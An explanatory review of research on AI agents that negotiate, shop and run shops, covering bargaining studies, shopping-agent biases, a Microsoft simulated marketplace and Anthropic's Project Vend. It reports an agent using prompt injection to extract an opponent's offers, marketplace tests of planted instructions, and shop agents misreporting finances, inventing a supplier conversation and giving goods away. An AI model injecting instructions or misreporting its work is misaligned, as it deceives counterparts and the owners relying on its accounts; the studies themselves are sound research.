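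Even so, the finding suggests a simple precaution. A buyer willing to pay $100 could tell the agent that the limit is $80. The agent then can't reveal the true limit, and it may haggle longer. But the buyer could miss a deal with a seller who won't go below $90.

### A tournament of instructions

Zhu and colleagues gave every model much the same instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) instead let people write their own instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Their February 2025 competition drew 278 entrants, many of them experienced negotiators.

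Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a table, and in the final, 197 agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, so no entrant benefited from facing easier opponents. There were 180,098 negotiations in all. The prizes were modest and included public recognition and access to a training programme.

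For each negotiation, the organisers combined an entrant's text with the agent's role and the facts of the case. They also told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, which in pilot tests made agents follow their entrants' advice much more closely.

In the chair and table negotiations, an agent's score was the gap between the agreed price and its best alternative, such as buying the same item from a shop at a known price. An agent that made no deal scored zero. In the rental and job negotiations, agents earned points for the terms they secured. These contracts covered several issues that mattered more to one side than the other, so agents could trade concessions. For instance, a tenant who doesn't mind a long lease can offer one in return for lower rent. The organisers also scored the total value the two sides created, the impression an agent left on its counterpart,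 and the number of messages it needed.

On average, agents reached a deal in 75% of negotiations over the table, 68% over the chair, 69% over the job and 63% over the rental. Individual results varied widely. In the chair negotiations, the best agent gained $49.13 on average and the worst $9.80. Both used the same model and faced the same opponents, so the difference must have come almost entirely from their instructions.

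Vaccaro and colleagues then had GPT-4.5 rate, from 0 to 100, how much each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmly advancing one's own interests). One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

Warm agents reached more deals, and in the rental and job negotiations they also earned more points and created more value. When negotiations ended in a deal, though, warm agents claimed less for themselves and dominant agents claimed more. Warmth seems to have helped by making the other side less likely to walk away. In the table negotiations, an agent whose prompt scored 50 points higher on warmth gained about $6 more on average, compared with a typical gain of about $37. Dominance had no detectable effect on the gain in that round.

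These are correlations, because entrants chose their own style, and people who write warm prompts may also write more careful ones. Entrants seem to have concluded the opposite from their preliminary results, since those who competed in both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant, on average, for the final.

Two entries illustrate the trade-off. "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away, so it claimed little value, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). "Therapist 2.0" told its agent to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when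 one side has alternatives so poor that it must put up with rudeness.

Some successful tactics have no real equivalent among people. An agent called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, sending its opponent what looked like a system instruction telling it to list three offers of its own, from opening to final, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. When the opponent later proposed something worse than its own final offer, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The agent was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% in its counterparts' ratings of the impression it left. Low ratings hurt it in this competition but wouldn't matter in a single purchase from a stranger.

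The other tactic was chain-of-thought reasoning, which here meant planning in writing before making an offer. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations first analysed its role, the value of each issue, its walkaway point and the other side's likely priorities. It was also instructed to hide this analysis from its opponent. Counterparts gave this agent the second-highest ratings in the competition. According to MIT Sloan, the overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared in this way before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Many newer models reason before they answer without being asked, so the tactic may give less of an advantage now.

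### When the buyer knows something the seller doesn't

In business, one side often knows more than the other about what a deal is worth. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a supply chain in which a buyer and seller agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows how strong demand will probably be. A buyer who expects strong sales has a reason to claim that demand will be weak. The seller can respond by offering a smaller, cheaper contract that would appeal only to a buyer who expects weak sales.

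In a study dated July 2026, Liang and Xu compared 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a theoretical benchmark, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best available given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and each side revises its beliefs correctly as offers arrive. For this game, theorists have worked out how fast such bargainers would agree and how they would divide the surplus. Liang and Xu told the agents the rules, payoffs and probabilities, but not how to play.

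The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, ignoring losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. Liang and Xu estimate that the delay would destroy 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the penalty for waiting. They treat this as a stress test, since two agents can exchange several messages in seconds. The estimate matters more for a firm that must wait a day for a manager to approve each offer.

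Weak models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the flagships. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75), apparently because they kept looking for better terms. They captured 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. So the newer flagships largely avoided the kind of losing deal that Zhu and colleagues saw, at least when the numbers were in the prompt. For models below the flagship level, Liang and Xu recommend software that checks every contract for profit before anyone signs.

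How much of the surplus an agent won depended partly on which company made its model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Qwen. Qwen's result could come from strong buying or weak selling. Matches between flagship models from different companies suggest weak selling, because Qwen, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller. Google's Gemini won 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

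A firm should therefore test a model in the role it will play. On these results, Gemini would suit a purchasing department better than a sales department, and Qwen would be a poor choice for selling. Within one company's range, the stronger model still did better. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, against the same seller, cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. These strengths and weaknesses may change with the next release.

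The strongest influence on the split was patience. Classical theory explains why. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, where both sides know everything, the side that makes the first offer gets

(1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

of the surplus. Here *d*₁ is the fraction of a deal's value that remains for the first side after one round of delay, and *d*₂ is the same for the second side. If both are 0.9, the first side gets 53%. If its own figure rises to 0.95, because it minds waiting less, it gets 69%. For the used bicycle with a $40 surplus, that is about $28 instead of $21.

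A principal can write any level of patience into an agent's prompt, whereas a person's patience depends on their circumstances. Liang and Xu found that these prompt settings accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus shares that their design could explain. The best setting depended on the agent's role and model.

This result depends on both agents knowing each other's stated patience. A real seller won't see the buyer's prompt and may not believe an agent that claims it can wait forever. If both principals write extreme patience into their prompts, the negotiation may run long without giving either side an advantage.

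Conversation also affected the split. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's buyer share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the split for Google's stronger models shifted in favour of sellers. Replacing free conversation with an offer form in a marketplace would therefore change who gains, and would also make agents harder to manipulate with words.

### Does the model matter more than the instructions?

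Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model fixed and varied the people who wrote the prompts. According to Liang and Xu, the differences between these people carried over into the agents' results and even grew larger. This seems to contradict Project Deal, where asking for aggressive bargaining made no clear difference.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the prompts were written. In both the Imas, Lee and Misra study and the competition, people wrote their own prompts, which could reflect everything they knew or believed about bargaining. In Project Deal, Anthropic wrote the prompts from interviews, which probably removed many differences in how skilfully people instruct an agent. Anthropic then tested only one trait, whether someone had asked for aggressive tactics.

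Testing only aggressive instructions is also a poor way to measure how much instructions matter in general, because an experiment could find no benefit from aggression even if instructions mattered a lot. In the competition, dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but the most hostile ones lost deals. Good preparation helped on nearly every measure.

The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect. In Project Deal, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of aggressive instructions on sellers runs from a loss of about $1 per item to a gain of almost $3. The advantage of having Opus as the seller falls inside that range. The estimate for buyers is even less certain. The trial therefore does not show that aggressive instructions matter less than the model.

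The competition has the opposite bias. Its organisers told the model to forget what it knew about negotiation, and every agent used the same model, so instructions could affect the result more than usual. Entrants also had days to test and refine their prompts, and they were competing for a prize. Project Deal's participants gave only a short interview and had little at stake. Ordinary shoppers will probably be more like them than like the entrants.

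Project Swap gives the fairest direct comparison because Anthropic varied both the model and the agents' ruthlessness. The model mattered more, but the experiment again compared a large change of model with a change of attitude, and we can infer little from it about the effect of telling an agent to plan before bargaining or to keep the budget secret.

The evidence so far suggests that an agent's model and its instructions both matter, and which matters more depends on how much each varies. Telling an agent to be tougher seems to do little, but changing its limits, its patience or how it prepares can do much more. A stronger model is less likely to accept a losing deal, whatever its instructions. None of these experiments let people write their own prompts for both a weak and a strong model in the same market. Such an experiment would show whether a careful prompt can make up for a weak model,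 which shoppers would need to know when deciding whether to pay for a better agent.

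## How do agents choose what to buy?

Most shops don't haggle, so an agent's main decision is which product to buy. A shopper who sends an agent to buy toothpaste may want to know whether it chose a tube for its price and reviews or because it was in the top row of the page. Asking the agent doesn't help much, because a language model can write a sensible reason for almost any choice. Researchers instead change a listing at random and check whether the agent's choice changes too.

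### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). The agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, with their titles, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Its prompt asked it to choose something that would suit a typical person, and the test ended when it added one product to the basket, without spending real money. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The main tests, which began in August 2025, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

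For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned three labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a warning that only a few remained. Products with the "Overall Pick" label were therefore no better, on average, than those without it, so if agents chose them more often, the label was the reason.

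To separate the effects, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics. It gives each product a score, *U*, which adds up the contributions of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product *j* is

exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + exp(*U*₂) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 picks a certain $20 mousepad 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. For this model, the "Overall Pick" label adds an estimated 1.060 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds by exp(1.060), or about 2.89. With the label, the mousepad's odds rise to 0.321, and the probability that the model picks it more than doubles to 0.321/1.321, or 24.3%.

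The same estimates can be used to calculate the price rise that would cancel the label's effect. The score falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price, so multiplying the price by exp(1.060/1.623), or 1.92, offsets the label. The seller could charge about $38 for the labelled mousepad and sell as many as it did at $20 without the label. This figure rests on limited data, though, because few of the experiment's random price changes came close to doubling the price. About two-thirds lay between a 26% cut and a 35% rise.

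The table shows how various changes would affect the selection rate of a product that each agent picks 10% of the time. The figures in the first three rows are from Allouah and colleagues, and the rest come from applying the same formula to their estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
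| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

Moving a product up one row made Claude and GPT-4.1 far more likely to choose it than cutting its price by a tenth did. A low-stock warning had no clear effect on these two models and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product.

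Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all favoured the top row, but each favoured a different column. If all eight products were identical, an agent with no position bias would choose each one 12.5% of the time. Claude would choose the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner about 37% of the time. Gemini would most often choose the one in the third column of the top row, about 20% of the time. A shop therefore can't design one page that puts its best products in the best position for every agent.

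Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The agent couldn't have known that the labels were random, and a real shop's endorsement may well be some indication of quality. A real shop may also put better products nearer the top. But an agent that can read all eight prices and ratings has less need of such hints. Telling the agents to disregard position made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened Gemini's preference for the top row. The position effects also remained when the agents read the products as a plain data list with no page layout.

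Telling the agents to prioritise price as well worked much better. With that instruction, a 10% price cut would raise GPT-4.1's chance of choosing a product from 10% to about 23%, compared with 11.6% without it. The shop's endorsement lost most of its influence, though some position bias remained. Shoppers who care about price should evidently tell the agent so, because an agent with no instructions relies on the model's assumptions about what a typical person wants.

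### Missing the cheapest of eight identical products

No choice in these tests is clearly wrong, since one shopper may prefer good reviews and another a low price. Allouah and colleagues therefore also tested agents on pages of eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, which made it the only sensible choice. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent bought one of the other seven. An agent choosing at random would do so 87.5% of the time.

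| Model | One item 1% cheaper | One item 10% cheaper | One item rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models usually did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7. When all eight prices differed by small random amounts, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong product 8.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 12.6% of the time.

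In some failures, the agent explained its choice as if all eight products were the same. In others, it identified the cheapest one but bought another, occasionally reasoning that the low price was probably a display error or that the "standard" price was safer. A 1% discount gives little reason for such caution, though a suspiciously cheap listing may be a scam.

These mistakes cost a shopper little. Missing a 1% discount on a $50 lamp, for example, wastes 50 cents. They matter more to sellers, who can't count on a small price cut to win a sale. When the prompt stated a requirement, such as a budget, a brand or a colour, the newest models almost always met it. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which picked the wrong colour 3.8% of the time.

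Allouah and colleagues didn't run the tests on people, so the results don't show whether agents choose worse than their owners would. They note that people also favour products that are endorsed or near the top of a page. The agents' price sensitivity was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers. The tests were also simpler than real shopping, because the agents couldn't open a product page, read the reviews or scroll down for more products.

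### Rewriting a title for a machine

If agents respond to listings in predictable ways, sellers can write listings to suit them. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to improve its title without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They gave the model the page, the product's features and how often the buying agent had chosen each competitor. They then repeated the same 200 shopping trials with the new title.

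One of the products was an Aothia desk pad. Its old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and listed half a dozen uses. The new one was shorter and opened with the size and material, followed by "Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad". The pad's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and by a statistically insignificant 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1, which had the largest increase, also wrote the new title, but one product is too few to show that models favour their own writing.

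Most rewrites had a much smaller effect. The average gain was 2.7 points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini, and 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer showed no significant change. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, not six. A rewrite costs almost nothing, so a seller can try several and keep the best. Real sellers won't have their competitors' sales figures, but they can get a fair estimate of a rewrite's effect by running the popular models on a copy of the page.

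The desk pad's new title was not deceptive, and a clear title helps human shoppers too. If every seller rewrites its titles this way, much of the advantage may disappear, but Allouah and colleagues tested only one seller at a time.

### A market where the sellers answer back

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, sends them questions, receives offers and pays. Each business's agent has access to that business's menu and prices. The customer's agent starts without information such as which restaurants have live music, and the restaurants' agents don't have access to how much the customer can spend.

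The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses. One market consisted of Mexican restaurants and the other of contractors. The businesses and customers were invented, and no real money moved. The customers' agents sent the simulated payments without anyone approving them.

Bansal and colleagues measured customers' gains in dollars. Each customer wants certain items and amenities. A purchase that includes all of them is worth twice the items' average price, and a purchase missing even one is worth nothing. The customer's gain is this value minus the price paid, and consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' gains. For example, one customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the plate costs $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22 to her. She gains $12 if she pays $10 for it, but loses $10 if she pays the same at a restaurant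 without live music. The measure probably exaggerates the harm from near misses, because most diners would still get some pleasure from the flautas.

For comparison, the researchers calculated what customers would gain if simple rules chose for them. The best possible rule is to buy from the cheapest business that meets every requirement. A weaker rule is to pick at random among those businesses. The two weakest rules leave out amenities. One is to buy from the cheapest business with the right menu, and the other is to buy from any business with that menu.

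The agents did well when the search results were good. When the marketplace gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result and beat a random choice among suitable businesses. In a more realistic version, agents wrote their own search queries and received pages of ten results, matched on menu items. All the models did worse, but the commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) still beat both rules that ignore amenities, so their conversations gave them useful information that the menus left out.

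Smaller models that anyone can download did worse overall. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B were competitive when they used the ideal search but did noticeably worse with the realistic one. Qwen3-14B sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought from businesses without comparing them.

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of restaurants in the search results from three to 100, customer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may not reflect what it can do. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

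Bansal and colleagues suspect two causes. A longer list contains more unsuitable businesses, and their replies take up more of the text the model has to read. The first reply is also more likely to come from an unsuitable business, which makes the agent's choices much worse if it tends to accept the first offer it receives.

### The first offer usually wins

The first offer an agent received won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and the third almost never won. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. This bias resembles a pattern Zhu and colleagues found in car negotiations, where buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford.

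In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. That 4.5-fold difference is a large advantage for answering a message quickly, but it is smaller than the 10- to 30-fold advantage they describe.

These agents had instructions to find a suitable business at the lowest price, and an agent loses little by waiting a few seconds for two more replies. Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible when the buyer can't easily wait, such as a person who needs a plumber tonight, or when the offers are nearly the same.

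The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different orders, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors. In ACES, GPT-4.1 and Gemini were both sensitive to position, but there the agent chose straight from the page. In the Microsoft market, the agent talked with the businesses first, so the order of the list may have mattered less because the order of the replies mattered more.

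A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. The agent might still favour the first offer on the list, but no seller could gain from that by replying faster.

### False credentials, fake reviews and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also tested five kinds of misleading text in some businesses' descriptions, comparing them with an honest description. Three used conventional persuasion: false credentials, invented reviews and popularity claims, and frightening claims about competitors. The other two were prompt injections. The basic version was written to look like an instruction to choose the business, and the stronger one added a fake emergency about its rivals.

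| Customer's agent | Persuasion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version, among restaurants |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest business | Often won all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially with false credentials and popularity claims | Often won all the payments |
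| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially with false credentials and popularity claims | Often won all the payments |

Qwen3-14B is not in the table because it made so few payments that its results say little about whether it could resist anything.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate, but it was also among the quickest to accept the first offer. Good results on a security test therefore don't show that an agent compares prices.

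These results also cover only a handful of texts that the researchers wrote in advance. A fraudster can try hundreds of versions against a popular model and use the one that works, so "virtually no effect" doesn't mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is safe from prompt injection.

### Did newer models fix any of this?

Newer models have improved most at avoiding simple mistakes. In about a third of trials, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed an item that was 10% cheaper, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-4.1 also resisted manipulation better than the older GPT-4o.

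Position and label effects have lasted longer. In a later poster on the ACES project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again report that position effects differ between models, that a sponsored label makes a product less likely to sell, and that the shop's endorsement makes a sale much more likely. The poster gives no figures for these effects, so they may be smaller than before.

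*A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) measures marketing phrases by how much extra a seller could charge before the agent switched to a rival product. It also summarises ABxLab, an earlier project that varied prices, ratings, product order and persuasive phrases for several models and found large, predictable shifts in what the agents chose. Position bias doesn't appear in every task. In an experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents and people chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and most models showed little position bias, less than the people did. Choosing a song is not much like comparing eight prices, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human shopper would be less biased.

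During the study by Allouah and colleagues, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and one of the model's position biases reversed. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, while the release favoured the top one. A seller who had paid for a position that suited the preview would have lost out as soon as the model changed.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found a bias that neither ACES nor the Microsoft market tested. When agents searched the web for themselves, they favoured some sources over others, even among items that met the user's request equally well. To isolate the effect, the researchers swapped the source names and left the rest of the text unchanged. If shopping agents have the same bias, an unknown shop could lose sales to a famous one that offers the same thing on the same terms.

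The figures for first-offer bias come from 2025 models. Newer models may show less of this bias, especially if they reason for longer before they pay.

### What sellers will learn to do

If agents accept the first offer, businesses will compete to be first. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $12 after one second and another offers the same meal for $10 after five seconds. An agent that always takes the first offer pays $12, and the slower restaurant gains nothing by cutting its price to $9. It would do better to spend the money from that price cut on a faster computer system. It could also send an offer before it has understood the request, which would make early offers worse for everyone.

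Advertising may survive, but its value will depend on which agents do the shopping. The "Sponsored" label makes agents less likely to choose a product, but an advertisement usually also buys a better position. By the ACES estimates, an advertisement that moves a product from the bottom row to the top would nearly triple its odds of selection by Claude Sonnet 4, even after accounting for the label's negative effect. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would raise the odds by only 8%.

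The shop itself gains the most influence because it decides which product gets the endorsement. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models what happens when a platform and its sellers both profit from agents' biases at shoppers' expense. It describes its harm estimates as conservative because agents have other weaknesses too. But it cites ACES as showing that Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all choose from the top half of the page 77% of the time. The ACES estimates imply about 77% for Claude and 74% for GPT-4.1, but only 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harm that depends on position would therefore vary considerably with the agent.

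Asking the shopper to approve each purchase protects her only partly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (November 2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that firms set prices knowing how agents choose. In its model, the shopper sees only the product her agent selected and buys it if it is worth the price to her. She would turn down a bad product, but she would approve a decent $38 mousepad without seeing an equally good one at $20.

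### When everyone sends the same shopper

Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, whereas human shoppers make different ones that partly cancel out across a market. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) argues that demand could become more uniform as people delegate shopping to agents, because a few companies train the leading models on overlapping data and in similar ways.

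Results from ACES suggest that a product's sales could depend on which model shoppers use. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one model of Fitbit fitness watch in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it in about 25%. At those rates, if a thousand people asked Claude Sonnet 4 to buy a fitness watch with no further instructions, about 450 would get that Fitbit. If they all switched to GPT-4.1, its maker would lose about 200 of those sales, even with the watch and its price unchanged. Two brands of stapler sold nothing in the trials.

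A model update can have the same effect even if nobody switches. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced its preview version, one Kenmore washing machine's market share fell by 25.6 percentage points, and the bestselling lamp and toilet paper also changed. A manufacturer might mistake such a drop in orders for a fault in its product.

Real demand should be less uniform than this, because people give their agents budgets, favourite brands and past orders, and the ACES prompt included none of these. Demand will probably be most uniform for things people don't care much about, such as staplers, which are also the purchases they seem most likely to leave entirely to an agent.

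## Can an agent run a shop without losing money?

An agent that runs a shop makes decisions every day with the same pot of money, whereas an agent that chooses one product from a page of eight makes a single decision and can lose at most the product's price. The shop agent has to buy stock, price it above cost, collect payment, keep enough cash to reorder and keep track of its orders from month to month. Since early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, have put agents in charge of real shops with real customers. Most of these shops lost money, and the early ones lost much of it through discounts, free goods and careless pricing.

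### A fridge full of tungsten

In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to the standing instructions quoted in Willison (2025), *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, was to generate profits, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

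Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and it answered customers on Slack. It could search the web and save notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. It could also email wholesalers and ask for someone to restock the shelves. Anthropic explains that the emails went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Customers paid real money, but Claudius only placed orders and never paid a supplier itself. People at Andon Labs supplied the goods.

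The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It then bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius said this was an excellent point and announced an end to the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Because nearly every customer could get the discount, it was effectively a price cut. For example, an item that costs the shop $8 and normally sells for $10 would bring in $7.50 after the discount,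 a loss of 50 cents.

Other errors cost it revenue. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15 a six-pack, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo.

The oddest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. After a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out what caused this. The threat to the supplier should worry a business, because an agent that drops its wholesaler over an imaginary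 conversation could leave the shop without stock.

### What Anthropic changed

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic reported on it in December 2025, Claudius had shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Most of the changes addressed a particular failure from the first phase.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Claudius sold goods for less than it paid | The inventory system always showed what each item had cost |
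| It quoted prices and delivery dates without research | It had to check both before answering a request |
| It risked ordering goods that customers never paid for | It could send payment links and collect the money first |
| It had a poor memory of past dealings | It got customer records and a tool for setting reminders |
| It gave discounts to anyone who asked | A second agent, acting as chief executive, had to approve financial decisions |

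Anthropic withheld a payment interface from Claudius so that a person would have to approve each purchase. The second phase's results therefore come from a shop in which a person could stop any bad purchase.

The results were much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought helped make even some types of tungsten cube profitable.

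Anthropic counts the mandatory checks among the changes that helped most. They raised prices and lengthened waits, but made both more realistic. Unlike an instruction to be careful with money, a mandatory check puts the supplier's price into the text the model reads just before it answers, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to look it up.

This is Anthropic's judgement, not the result of a controlled comparison. The company changed the model, tools and prompts over the same few months. Customers were also starting to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

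A newer model alone was apparently not enough. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and their sales totaled over $14,000. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

One of those agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, the model that Claudius used at the start of the second phase. It offered customers $50 of store credit for $1. A customer called Ben asked for a thousand of these, which came to $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent agreed and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit, so he paid nothing. Andon Labs calls this a loss of $49,000, although the shop owed Ben goods rather than cash, and the agent later cancelled orders from the promotion after asking staff for guidance. In its request to staff, the agent still listed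 Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. A spending limit or a person approving purchases wouldn't have prevented the deal, because the agent wasn't buying anything.

### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

The chief executive, Seymour Cash, set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it on Slack. In one message, Cash gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20, and a gap of $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80, which suggests that ordinary software should do a shop's arithmetic.

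After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up all the revenue from a sale with either one. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total.

This approval rate doesn't prove much by itself, because a good shop grants most refund requests and Claudius may have stopped asking for things it expected Cash to refuse. But Anthropic, which could read the requests, thought the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. It points out that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

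A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose Claudius and its supervisor would each approve one in five of the bad deals that customers propose. If their errors are unrelated, only one in 25 bad deals gets through, but if they approve the same ones, one in five still does, and the shop pays for a supervisor without avoiding any bad deals.

Two copies of a model are likely to be closer to the second case. The same training made both eager to please, so an argument that persuades one will often persuade the other. The supervisor may also learn about a customer from the agent it supervises, whose account already includes the customer's false claim.

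The copies can also make each other worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Cash had exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs found that such language tends to escalate when models talk to themselves or each other, and that in extreme cases the models stop using their tools efficiently. One of Andon Labs' chief-executive agents, also running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote of a "nuclear payment" apocalypse because staff had been slow to process some refunds.

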